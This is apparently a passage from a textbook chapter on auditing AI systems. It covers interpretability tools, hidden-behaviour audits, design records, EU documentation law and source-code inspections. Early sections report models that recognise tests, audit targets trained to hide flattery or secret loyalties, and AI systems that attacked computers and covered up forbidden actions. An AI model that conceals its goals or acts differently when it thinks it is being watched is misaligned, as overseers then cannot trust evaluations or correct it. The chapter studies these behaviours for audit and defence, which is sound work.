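Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude sometimes treated a situation as a test. In a test of whether it would take destructive actions while writing code, such as deleting important files, these signs appeared in 16% of the tool's descriptions, though Claude never wrote that it was being tested. The figure was 26% on a well-known set of coding problems and less than 1% in real conversations. This matters because a model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently with customers.

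But the descriptions can be wrong. One attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that didn't contain it. An inspector can catch this error by checking the transcript, but can't check a description of the model's internal reasoning that way. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes rather than trust single statements, and try to confirm what they find by other methods. The tool also writes hundreds of tokens about each activation, so using it on every token of a long transcript is impractical.

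### Searching for hidden behaviour

An auditor may not know what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is. To compare tools for this kind of search, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 language models with known faults. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, and trained four models for each. They instilled the behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents that described it, and used two ways of teaching the model not to admit it.

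The investigator was an AI agent that could always chat with the model and change the model's system prompt. In most of the 13 set-ups, it also had an extra tool. It ran 16 times on each model in each set-up and ended each run with ten guesses. Another language model judged whether any guess was right.

| Extra help for the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
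| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the reply, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| These three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Altering activations to make replies more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to activations. They did better because the helper wrote many varied prompts, ran them and returned the results. One target model praised people lavishly only if they worked at Anthropic, so an investigator who never mentioned Anthropic would see nothing odd. When a tool made the model write messages as if it were the user, some messages introduced the user as an Anthropic researcher. The investigator sent those messages back to the model, and it responded with lavish praise.

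Activation tools helped on some models. On models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In one case, ordinary chat never exposed a model's hostility to AI regulation, but the investigator learned which subject to ask about from sparse autoencoder features such as "AI governance and oversight". On models with stronger concealment training, tools that had helped with easier targets often made the results worse.

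Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator agent, checking whether their output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that passed this test often failed to improve the investigation. The agent might use a good tool five or ten times and then go back to chatting. It followed false leads, and sometimes it saw the hidden behaviour but dismissed it as incidental. The data scientists who overlooked a spike in an age chart also had the evidence in front of them. People might use these tools better than this agent did, but a provider that advertises an accurate tool should still have to show that investigators find more with it.

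In a separate test, Anthropic gave auditors a model with a hidden motive behind dozens of odd behaviors, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. The auditors identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with natural-language autoencoders, compared with less than 3% without them.

### Testing a suspected cause

An inspector who has already seen a model behave oddly can test explanations of the behaviour with black-box access alone. She states a possible cause, edits the prompt to remove it, and measures whether the behaviour becomes less common. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this check in a system called CHIVE.

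A user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain an animation script. One function in the script, randomNum(max, min), multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. For randomNum(10, 2), the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually described the range as 2 to 9.

1. **State the behaviour as a yes-or-no question.** Does the response treat "max" as roughly the top of the range? The question must stay the same throughout, so that the inspector can't adjust it to suit the results.
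2. **Measure how often it happens.** Out of 30 responses to the original prompt, 26 made the mistake, or 87%.
3. **State a cause that predicts something.** Perhaps the names "max" and "min" misled the model. If so, neutral names should prevent the mistake.
4. **Change only that.** The edited prompt called the two numbers "a" and "b" and left the rest of the code alone.
5. **Sample 30 new responses and compare.** Only one made the mistake, or 3%. The rate had fallen by 83 percentage points.
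6. **Try other explanations and other edits.** Names such as "upper" and "lower" also triggered the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it.

The repetition is necessary because a model's responses vary. If a behaviour occurs half the time, two batches of 30 responses to the same prompt can differ by about 25 percentage points by chance. CHIVE counts an edit as having an effect only if it changes the behaviour's rate by at least 50 points, and as having no effect if the change is 15 points or less. Detecting smaller effects takes more responses.

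The bank can do the same with its summaries. It could replace "freelance" with "salaried" in the applicant's file, leave the statements as they are, and count how often "irregular" appears in 30 summaries of each version. If the count falls from 24 to 3, "freelance" is influencing how the model describes her income. The bank should then repeat the check on other files, since one result doesn't show how many applicants are affected. A compliance officer can run this check by hand without programming, though it would be tedious. CHIVE's automated investigations, each with 5 to 15 experiments, cost roughly $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating model.

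The cause may lie in the bank's own instructions. In another CHIVE case, a model invented a file name while using a software tool. The system prompt had told it to reply with "NO other text". Without that rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing.

The inspector can also ask the model why it wrote something, but she should treat the answer as another guess to test. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and the models improved substantially. But a different model trained on the same evidence predicted those changes just as well. They found no sign that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour.

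### Whether activation tools add to the transcript

CHIVE also let the researchers test activation tools against known results. They gave AI predictors a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some predictors had only the transcript and the edit. Others could also consult a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder up to five times.

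None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two target models, and this held for predictors from three companies. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the researchers varied the number of consultations and the amount of text the tools read. The predictors' AUC, the same measure of ranking as in the pneumonia study, changed by between −0.012 and +0.004, which is indistinguishable from no change. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings, without success.

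The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which the transcript already showed, but they almost never connected the two. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases. Some of its output helped. For the Gemma script, it described the model as generating a number "between min and max", which pointed towards the names. Elsewhere, the tools missed the cause or misled the predictor.

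This fits reasonably well with the earlier successes. When researchers implant a secret word or motive, the activations contain a concept that isn't in the prompt, so it stands out. In CHIVE's cases, the cause was usually an ordinary part of the prompt, and it was hard to tell which part mattered.

In their summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why the tools may still help in harder cases. Most of CHIVE's behaviours were simple, such as a coding mistake or an unusual choice in a story, and more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have a clearer internal representation. Investigators also tend to rely on unusually specific or surprising readings, which may be more informative than average. Sometimes they want to know what a model represented when it acted, such as whether it registered that it was concealing something, and this can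 be worth knowing even if it doesn't show what caused the action.

The most important reason is that some questions can't be tested with an edit that changes only one thing. An inspector can rename "max", but she can't easily remove only a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. Activation tools are most valuable in such cases, but their answers are also hard to check. Karvonen and colleagues concede that the tools' failure on simple, checkable behaviour is not encouraging for these cases. They advise treating causal claims based on the tools only as "suggestive evidence".

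Supporters also value the tools for suggesting causes that nobody had considered. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had helped explain a behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, but an inspector without white-box access can get a useful list of possible causes by asking another model.

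Even so, demand for activation tools is growing. Lindsey notes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on translating activations into text. But Lindsey's team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An alarm from such a monitor is a good reason to read the transcript and test possible causes, but the absence of an alarm is not enough to rule out misbehaviour.

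## Keeping a design record

An inspector who studies a bank's lending model can see that it ignores applicants' postcodes. She can't tell from the model whether somebody left them out on purpose, what the bank gave up by omitting them, or who is allowed to change the decision. She needs a design record, the documents that state what a system is for, what its makers decided and why, and how they tested it.

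### Six kinds of record

| Record | What it holds | Who at the bank needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Where a dataset came from, who is in it, how people cleaned and labelled it, and which uses it doesn't suit | Developer, outside auditor |
| Model card | A model's purpose, test results and known limits | Credit-risk expert, loan officer |
| System card | The same for the whole product, including safeguards and human review | Compliance officer, authority |
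| Decision record | One choice, the options rejected, the reason and the person responsible | Manager, auditor, the next developer |
| Test report | What somebody tested, on which version and data, with what result | Credit-risk expert, auditor |
| Operating log | What the system did in each case, recorded automatically | Compliance officer, auditor |

*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed the first of these. A datasheet has sections on why people made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what others may use it for, and who distributes and maintains it. The provider of the bank's model should have noted in the section on contents that hardly any borrowers in the dataset were self-employed.

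Ahuja and colleagues compare a model card to the leaflet in a box of medicine, because developers, testers and users should all be able to read it. The provider's model card covers only the score. The bank chose the cut-off and the loan officer's review, so those belong in a system card.

A log entry for the applicant who scored 570 would include the time, the model's version, the 20 inputs (including her out-of-date income), the score, and the loan officer's decision. An agent's log, usually called a trace, lists its steps, its tool calls and their results. Logs rarely contain reasons, so the bank also needs decision records.

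### One decision in full

Suppose the provider had offered the bank a version of the model with a 21st input, the applicant's postcode. The bank declined and wrote this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | No postcode in the lending model, from version 3.2 |
| Responsible | Head of credit risk, 9 March 2026, on the compliance officer's advice |
| Purpose | Predict default without penalising people for where they live. Postcode can stand in for ethnic origin |
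| Alternatives | A: full postcode. B: region only. C: no location in the model, with postcodes kept in a separate file for checks. We chose C |
| Test | 40,000 past loans, of which 2,000 defaulted. Each version refused the 8,000 it rated riskiest (results below) |
| Remaining risk | Other inputs may reveal location. The test covers only people to whom we lent, not those we refused |
| Reopen if | Anyone proposes an input linked to location, or the gap in refusal rates between the two groups of districts grows by more than 3 percentage points from its March 2026 level |

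The test results compare districts where most residents belong to an ethnic minority with all the others. "Reliable" means that the borrower repaid.

| Version | Defaulters refused | Reliable borrowers refused, minority districts | Reliable borrowers refused, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: full postcode | 1,100 | 1,500 of 5,000 (30%) | 5,400 of 33,000 (16%) |
| B: region only | 1,085 | 1,250 of 5,000 (25%) | 5,665 of 33,000 (17%) |
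| C: no location | 1,080 | 1,000 of 5,000 (20%) | 5,920 of 33,000 (18%) |

Leaving out postcode means approving 20 more borrowers who default. It also means approving 500 more reliable borrowers in the minority districts and turning down 520 more reliable borrowers elsewhere. An entry that mentioned only the 500 would have made the choice seem to have no drawbacks.

A manager can use the entry when a colleague suggests adding postcode to cut losses. If the average default costs €4,000, the bank could save at most about €80,000 on 40,000 loans, plus the interest from 20 more good borrowers. She can weigh that against the refusals in the minority districts and the legal risk, and she knows whose approval she would need.

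The auditor should check whether the entry is true. If she changes only the postcode on an application and the score changes, the running model isn't the one the entry describes. She can also rerun the test, check that the test report is older than the decision, and use the logs and the separate postcode file to calculate the current gap in refusals. If the gap exceeded the limit in June and nobody reopened the decision, the bank has a management problem even if its model works as designed.

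Two years later, a developer wants to add the distance to the nearest branch as an input because it improves predictions. She searches the records for "location", finds the entry and sees that her idea reopens the decision to remove postcode. She therefore repeats the test with the new input before going further. Without the entry, she might have added a proxy for postcode to the model.

### What EU law requires

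Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before putting the system on the market, and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include:

- the system's purpose, version and instructions for use
- how the provider built it, including any models or tools from other companies
- the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them
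- where the training data came from, and how people selected, labelled and cleaned them
- which human oversight measures the system needs
- test methods and results, with reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- the system's limits, its accuracy for particular groups, and foreseeable risks
- changes over the system's life, and a plan for monitoring it after sale.

Small companies may use a simplified form. The provider has to keep the documentation for ten years.

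The list is good, but it serves the authorities, who have a right to see the file. The bank gets only the instructions for use, so it should ask for the rest in the contract if it wants it. Article 11 also binds only the provider, so it wouldn't require the bank to write its own entry on postcode. Annex IV covers reasons and trade-offs, but it doesn't require a record of which event should reopen a decision.

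Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes, monitor the system after sale, and monitor its operation. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification: when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who checked the match. A lender and its provider must therefore decide for themselves which fields to log.

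A bank that uses an AI system to score borrowers should also consider how long to keep the logs. The legal minimum is six months, but a borrower may take two years to default. A bank that deletes everything after six months can't compare its scores with who defaulted later, and an applicant who complains in the eighth month may find that the evidence is gone. Data protection law limits how long the bank may keep personal data, so it needs a reason for whatever period it chooses.

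The makers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have had separate duties since August 2025. A voluntary EU code of practice includes a documentation form for them. On it, they record the model's release date, architecture, size, licence and intended uses, and how much computing power and energy they used. They also explain how they trained the model, why they made the main design choices, where the data came from, and what they did about unsuitable or biased data.

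A company that builds a product on the model, such as the bank's summary tool, receives the parts of this form it needs to do so, including the permitted uses. Only the authorities can get the part that explains the design choices, and they have to request it. The public has a right only to a separate summary of the training data.

The code also requires signatories that make the most capable models to document who assesses whether their risk controls work, and to report the results to the board or a similar body. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains these requirements and suggests that internal auditors draw on policies and organisation charts, internal reports and system documentation, interviews and incident records, and technical material such as logs and code. The technical material gives better assurance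 but is also the most dangerous to leak.

### Recording who oversees what

A company can document its model thoroughly and still have no record of who is supposed to stop it. Gaube and colleagues offer a three-part template for recording oversight. The first part describes the task: its goals and risks, the AI system, the people who use it, and the organisation around them. The second describes the oversight: its purpose, any warning tools, who the overseers are, what they know, what authority they have, and whom they report to. The third describes what each overseer monitors and how they assess risks, make decisions, and intervene. An organisation fills in the second and third parts separately for real-time, systemic and compliance oversight.

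One of the paper's examples is a system that scores job applicants from 0 to 100 on their recorded video interviews. One module transcribes the answers, and another rates them. The rating module was trained on 1,000 earlier applicants. Poor sound leads to transcription mistakes, especially when English isn't the applicant's first language, and the mistakes can lower the score.

| | Hiring manager (real-time) | Technician (systemic) | Compliance officer |
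|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors | Sound quality and transcription errors for each applicant | Performance over time and scores by group | Whether reported problems are fairness problems |
| Can intervene by | Ignoring the score and judging the applicant herself | Warning the others, stopping the rating module | Warning the others, stopping the module, proposing a remedy |

Filling in the template showed that two formally designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other, and that the hiring manager may have too many applicants and too little time to notice bad scores.

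The completed example has gaps. It gives no transcription error rate above which the manager must ignore the score, and leaves each overseer to decide when to intervene. An employer could add a line such as "If more than 15% of the words are wrong, the hiring manager watches the video and disregards the score." Both the technician and the compliance officer can stop the module, but the example doesn't specify which of them should. Gaube and colleagues also tried the template on three other cases: air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They filled in all four themselves, so the exercise shows that the template can expose problems on paper, but it doesn't show that people who use it oversee a system better.

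### Recording what an evaluator could see

An auditor's statement that she "found no discrimination" means little unless readers know what she could examine. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard way to record this. An audit card covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The auditors should justify their choices throughout and state their assumptions and the limits of their findings.

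For the bank, part of a card might read: "The bank paid two auditors for ten working days. They had black-box access to version 3.2 and could read the design record, but they had no access to the weights or training data. The findings lapse when the provider retrains the model." A reader would know from this that the auditors couldn't have counted the self-employed borrowers in the training data.

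Evaluation reports on AI models often omit details of how the evaluation was done. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports on leading models from 2023 to early 2025. Only seven specified the evaluators' access and resources, and three covered matters such as how the evaluators were selected or their conflicts of interest. None specified when its findings would go out of date. The researchers also examined 21 laws, standards and company policies, and found provisions for reporting access and resources in two. They scored only what the reports disclosed, so a weak evaluation could have scored well if its report disclosed the weaknesses.

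### How complete published records are

Most of the evidence on completeness comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Model cards there have become more common. In July 2022, 40% of the site's models (21,902 of 55,280) had a non-empty card, according to *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023). *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) later found cards for 67% of models. Half of those cards had about 238 words or fewer.

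The largest study of their contents is *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026). It covers the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. A program turned each model's public information into a standard inventory and found training datasets for 39% of the models, technical limitations for 17% and an assessment of safety risks for 10%. Almost every inventory had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

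Some of these figures probably reflect the program's limits more than the developers' omissions. The program found no statement of intended use for any model, but people who read model cards do find such information. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in the cards of 12 of 18 popular models. In a more varied sample of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that about 60% listed uses to avoid. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and test scores, but only about 20% covered how to interpret the model. The program may also have supplied some of the placeholders. Even so, a company that screens thousands of models by machine will miss the same information.

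Large companies don't always do better. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of general-purpose models on their disclosure of 100 items of information. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, those two shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks.

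The fall is hard to interpret, because the index changed many of its items and added new companies. The researchers also had to gather the information themselves for six companies, whereas in 2024 every company submitted a report. But some companies clearly became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't tell how many of the test answers were in that data.

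### An experiment with a datasheet

Longer documents are useful only if they change what somebody notices or does. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested this with 23 machine learning engineers and students. Each had about 25 minutes to plan, while thinking aloud, a face recognition system that would help a jewellery chain spot repeat thieves and "suspicious behaviour". All received 171 photographs, of which 89% appeared to show white people and 71% men. Boyd also gave a datasheet to 11 participants, chosen at random.

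Seven of those 11 raised an ethical problem without being asked, compared with four of the 12 who had no datasheet. The difference is encouraging but weak evidence. If the datasheet had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour in about 15% of such experiments. The datasheet also disclosed that the photographs came from a mostly white and male source, which a less candid author might have left out.

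The recordings show how the datasheet helped. One engineer joked through much of it, dismissing it as irrelevant to the task, but began to feel "uncomfortable" on reading that nobody had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs. Another was partly reassured that the datasheet existed, because this suggested somebody had already discussed the concerns. That engineer still read it critically, but a busier reader might have relied on the reassurance.

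Eight people without a datasheet hadn't raised a problem, but all of them named one in the interview afterwards. Five did so only when Boyd asked directly about ethical or legal issues. So asking engineers a direct question during their work might achieve some of the benefit of a datasheet with much less effort.

### How records go wrong

Some teams write the design record after they have built the system and invent reasons for their decisions. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) notes that people mostly document datasets that already exist, when it is too late to collect them differently. The usual signs of a record written afterward are a batch of entries from the week before launch, decisions with no rejected options, and tests that are newer than the decisions they supposedly informed. Microsoft sensibly advises teams using its datasheet template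 to read all the questions before collecting any data, then answer each one at the stage it concerns.

Other records were accurate once but no longer match the running system. The log might show version 3.4 while the model card covers 3.2, or show 21 inputs while the card lists 20. *Datasheets for Datasets* recommends publishing an updated datasheet with each new version of a dataset that seldom changes. The bank could also have its release software block any model whose version number doesn't appear in an approved record. This would catch a missing record, but not an old record in which someone had changed only the version number.

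The hardest failure to prove in a design record is text too general to check. *Ethics Sheets for AI Tasks* (2021) warns of boilerplate written without real thought about the ethical issues. For example, "The model may be less accurate for some groups" would be true of almost any model. It is more useful to write "We tested it on only 212 self-employed borrowers", because that claim could be shown to be false and helps the loan officer know when to be careful. An auditor can pick ten sentences from a record and ask what evidence would show each to be false. If nobody can answer for most of them, the record is of little use to her.

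### Discipline or formality

Supporters of documentation argue that it improves the system as well as informing inspectors. Developers who must record test results and alternatives to using postcode have to run the tests and think of alternatives first. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) cites a survey of AI projects in India, Africa and the United States in which insufficient documentation helped trigger compounding data problems in 20% of 53 cases.

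Sceptics reply that organisations will write whatever the form demands and carry on as before. Writing the record takes time that people could spend testing the system. A frank record also carries a legal risk, as *Datasheets for Datasets* acknowledges, because it may expose its owner to claims or reveal confidential information. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer vague wording that an auditor can't use.

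A complete record doesn't guarantee a good model either. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) checked 500 model cards by hand and found only a weak link between how complete a card was and how well the model performed. Documentation is still useful, because a card is meant to describe a model accurately even if the model is poor, but a complete card is not a good reason to choose a model.

There is little direct evidence that writing records makes design more disciplined. Boyd, for example, tested people who read a datasheet, not people who wrote one. The sceptics' prediction seems right where nothing depends on the document. It is less convincing where a missing test can stop a release, or where a developer has to respond to an old entry before adding a new input. The bank can find out which kind of record it keeps by counting the decisions it changed, delayed or reopened in the past year because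 of an entry. If there are none, the bank should ask why before it adds another form.

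## Inspecting source code and data

Suppose that, according to the bank's design record, the provider filled in missing incomes "by a standard method". An auditor has to inspect the code and the data to find out what the method was and whom it affected.

### What each material can show

| Material | What an inspector can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | How the system prepares an application, calls the model and applies rules to the score | What the model learned, and whether this code is the code in use |
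| Configuration (settings stored outside the code) | Cut-offs, switches, which model version is active | Who chose the settings and why, and what they were last month |
| Weights | With the code, the exact score for any application | Whether the score is right or fair |
| Training data | Who is in it, who is missing, mistakes in the records | What the model made of them |
| Test data | What the reported accuracy is based on | How the model does on other kinds of people |
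| Operating data (logs and later repayments) | What the system did to real applicants | Why it did so, and whether refused applicants would have repaid |

An inspector needs several of these to check a rule such as the bank's cut-off of 600. The program may contain only the instruction to refuse anyone below a value called CUTOFF. The number is in a settings file, which an employee could edit without changing the code.

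### Whether publishing code is enough

Campaigners often ask organisations to publish their source code. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) argues that publishing it is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair.

Inspecting source code is insufficient partly because experts miss things. Heartbleed, a serious security flaw in widely used internet software, went unnoticed for two years in code that anyone could read. Commercial tools designed to catch that kind of error missed it too. A program's behaviour also depends on things outside its code, such as the time of day or the version of other software on the computer. With a learned model, the rule that determines its decisions isn't in the source code.

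Publishing a rule also does not prove that an organisation used it in a particular case. Kroll and colleagues discuss the American lottery for immigrant visas, where an official could rerun a fair lottery program until a friend won. The result would still be consistent with the code.

Disclosing source code is often unnecessary because cryptography can prove some facts about a secret program. A bank that scores applicants could publish a cryptographic commitment, which acts as a digital seal on its model, before it scores anyone. If a court later demanded the model, it could use the seal to check whether the bank had changed it. With a zero-knowledge proof, the bank could show that an applicant's score came from the sealed model without revealing the model. These tools can establish what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, meaning that the organisation applied the same announced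 rules in every case. A system's designers have to plan for such proofs from the start, and the proofs can require a lot of computation.

Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that a bank can apply a bad rule the same way every time. They also describe methods for building fairer systems, but Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that technical tools alone can't prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie in society and not in the code.

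The best practical argument for opening code is that reviewers have found faults that the owners had kept from everyone else. This is consistent with the position of Kroll and colleagues, who did not claim that reading code was useless.

### New York's DNA program

A swab from a gun may carry DNA from several people. New York City's medical examiner built the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to estimate whether a suspect was one of them. It calculates a likelihood ratio:

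LR = probability of the DNA results if the suspect contributed ÷ probability if the suspect did not

A ratio above 1 is evidence against the suspect, and a ratio below 1 is evidence in the suspect's favor. FST calculated a ratio at each of 15 places in the genome, called loci, and multiplied the ratios together.

The laboratory began using FST in April 2011, took it offline almost immediately, changed it and brought it back in June. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, by Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, describes a function added in that period. At each locus, the function added up the frequencies of the sample's DNA variants in each of four population groups. If the total reached 0.97 in any group, the program dropped the locus. Totals above 1 should be impossible but occurred in practice, and the laboratory discarded the loci instead of fixing the cause.

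Dropping a locus could remove evidence that helps the defendant. Suppose the likelihood ratios for 14 loci multiply to 50 and the ratio for the last locus is 0.01. The full result is 0.5, which favors the defendant, but without the last locus it is 50, which favors the prosecution.

The laboratory didn't report the change to the state commission that had approved FST, and for years it refused to let defence experts see the code. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the laboratory to give the code to the defence in one case, and the experts found the function. She later made the code public at ProPublica's request, and ProPublica posted it online (*Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*).

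Matthews and colleagues could then run FST with the function switched on and off. They used 439 DNA mixtures from the laboratory's validation study, so they knew whose DNA each contained. The function dropped data in 104 of the mixtures, or 24%. They also compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed, for a total of 28,000 comparisons.

They conclude that the function skewed results towards implicating innocent people, but their tables support this only weakly. FST wrongly pointed towards a non-contributor 23 times with the function on and 23 times with it off, though nine of those results counted as at least "moderate" evidence with it on, compared with five with it off. More seriously, the laboratory altered an approved program, used it in about 1,350 criminal cases, and left defendants with no way to discover the change. An official later swore that the change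 hadn't affected the methodology.

### A code inspection in order

1. **Confirm that the code matches the version in use.** The auditor computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, for the program she received and for the one on the bank's server. She does the same for the model file and the settings. If she can't reach the server, she can fall back on comparing her copy's scores with the logged ones. This is weaker evidence, because the running program might treat some untested applicant differently.

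2. **Trace one case from input to decision.** It is usually easiest to start at the end. The bank's letter refused the applicant because her score of 570 was below 600. The score came from version 3.2 of the model, and the income of €31,000 came from a customer file. The auditor now reads the code that updates this file, and finds that it does so only when a customer opens a new account. Nobody would have noticed that line without a wrong income to follow.

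3. **Read the data cleaning and the thresholds.** These are often a few dull lines with large effects. The auditor lists every fixed number, such as FST's 0.97, and asks who chose it, what happens on either side of it, and how many cases it touches. She also looks for discarded records, capped values and substitutes for missing data. FST's programmers had described the deletion openly in a comment above the function, so a reviewer only needed permission to read it.

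4. **Rerun the tests.** The auditor repeats the provider's tests on the same version and data, and should get the same results. Then she adds tests of her own. Here reading the code saves work. If it treats every income above €150,000 as €150,000, one test above that level covers all the others.

In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) used a backwards trace like the one in step 2 on a release of about 615,000 lines. They also checked whether the running system could reach a given piece of code, which is easy to forget. Old code often stays in a program after its makers stop using it, so an abandoned postcode function at the bank could give the auditor a false alarm.

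Nathaniel Adams, who reviewed FST for the defence, says in ABA Journal's *Defense lawyers want to peek behind the curtain of probabilistic genotyping* that access to source code may not be enough. Matthews, Adams and their colleagues also want laboratories to favour products that come with change logs, lists of known bugs, and internal test plans and results.

### Testing without knowing the right answer

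Nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio for a DNA mixture, even one made in a laboratory, or the exact risk that one applicant will default. Two kinds of test work without these values.

In **differential testing**, the tester gives the same input to several systems that do the same job and studies the cases where they disagree. Running FST with and without its deletion function was one such test. The bank could put 10,000 past applications through versions 3.1 and 3.2 of its model. If the decisions differ in 300 cases, a credit-risk expert can read those 300 files instead of all 10,000. The disagreement doesn't show which version is wrong, and two versions trained on the same faulty records may make the same mistake.

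**Metamorphic testing**, the method behind the earlier example of adding keywords to a CV, needs only one system. For the lending model, the rule could be that if an applicant's income rises and nothing else changes, her risk must not rise. In symbols, with f as the model's estimate of risk and z as the other facts about her:

f(higher income, z) ≤ f(lower income, z)

The tester takes a real application, raises the income in steps and scores each version. She has to recalculate any input that depends on income, such as debt as a share of income, or she will be testing an impossible person. For the applicant who scored 570, the results might be:

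| Income entered | Score | Risk of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| €31,000 | 570 | 0.12 | Refuse |
| €36,000 | 600 | 0.10 | Lend |
| €38,000 | 561 | 0.13 | Refuse |
| €39,000 | 609 | 0.09 | Lend |
| €42,000 | 621 | 0.08 | Lend |

The model breaks the rule at €38,000. Black-box access was enough to find the fault, but the cause is in the data-cleaning code. The "standard method" replaced every missing income with the average, €38,000. Borrowers who left the box empty defaulted more often, so the model learned to treat that exact figure as a sign of risk, and it now overstates the risk of lending to people who really earn €38,000. The provider should record "income missing" as a separate fact and retrain the model.

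Passing the test would prove much less than failing it, because a model that gave every applicant the same score would pass, and so would one that ignored income. The rule is also partly a policy choice, because if the records show that some better-paid borrowers default more often, the bank has to decide whether the model may use that pattern.

Peng and Jagadeesan Nair (2026), in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, applied the method to neural networks that estimate how to run a power grid cheaply. They changed the description of a grid in 13 ways that should not affect the answer, such as renumbering its connection points. They tested two trained models and, for comparison, 15 untrained networks. All 17 failed at least six of the 13 tests.

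For one trained model, Peng and Jagadeesan Nair then read the source code and swapped intermediate values until the discrepancy shrank. This pointed to an indexing bug and three poor choices in how the program prepared its inputs. They haven't yet tested a repaired model, so the diagnosis is likely correct but unconfirmed. An ordinary accuracy test on one description of each grid could not have revealed the problem.

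### What X left out

In 2023, the social network X, formerly Twitter, published code for the system that chooses posts for its users, including the system's engagement formula. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* says no major platform had published such a formula before. Learned models predict how likely a user is to like a post, reply to it and so on. The formula multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. The weight for a reply was 27 times the weight for a like. Outsiders could see what the company valued, but they couldn't calculate which posts anyone would see because the release didn't include the models.

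Bekavac and Mayer studied a later release, from 2025. They sorted its components into four classes:

- **Fully inspectable:** the release contains both the logic and the numbers.
- **Parameter-dependent:** the logic is visible, but X sets the numbers elsewhere. For example, the code multiplies the scores of posts from accounts a user doesn't follow by 0.75, unless X has overridden that value.
- **Interface only:** a reader can see that the program calls another service, but not how that service works.
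- **Opaque:** only a name appears.

The components that filter and rank posts fell mainly into the last two classes. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where running code depended on a model, service, list or setting that X hadn't released. Some of the missing parts involve Grok, a large language model that X now uses to label and rank posts. They also found 36 references to missing settings in code left over from 2023. These would have looked like further gaps if they hadn't checked whether the code was still in use.

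X published another version of its algorithm in January 2026. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), X left out the weights for likes and replies "for security reasons" and gave no information about the training data. One researcher complained that they had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs. This complaint may be out of date, since release notes from X (2026) describe a runnable pipeline added in May. The pipeline would help an auditor only if its model behaves like the one X uses.

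X voluntarily published more than its competitors. Still, a bank that buys a model can ask for more, and could require in the contract that its auditor be able to fully inspect every component that can cause a refusal.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

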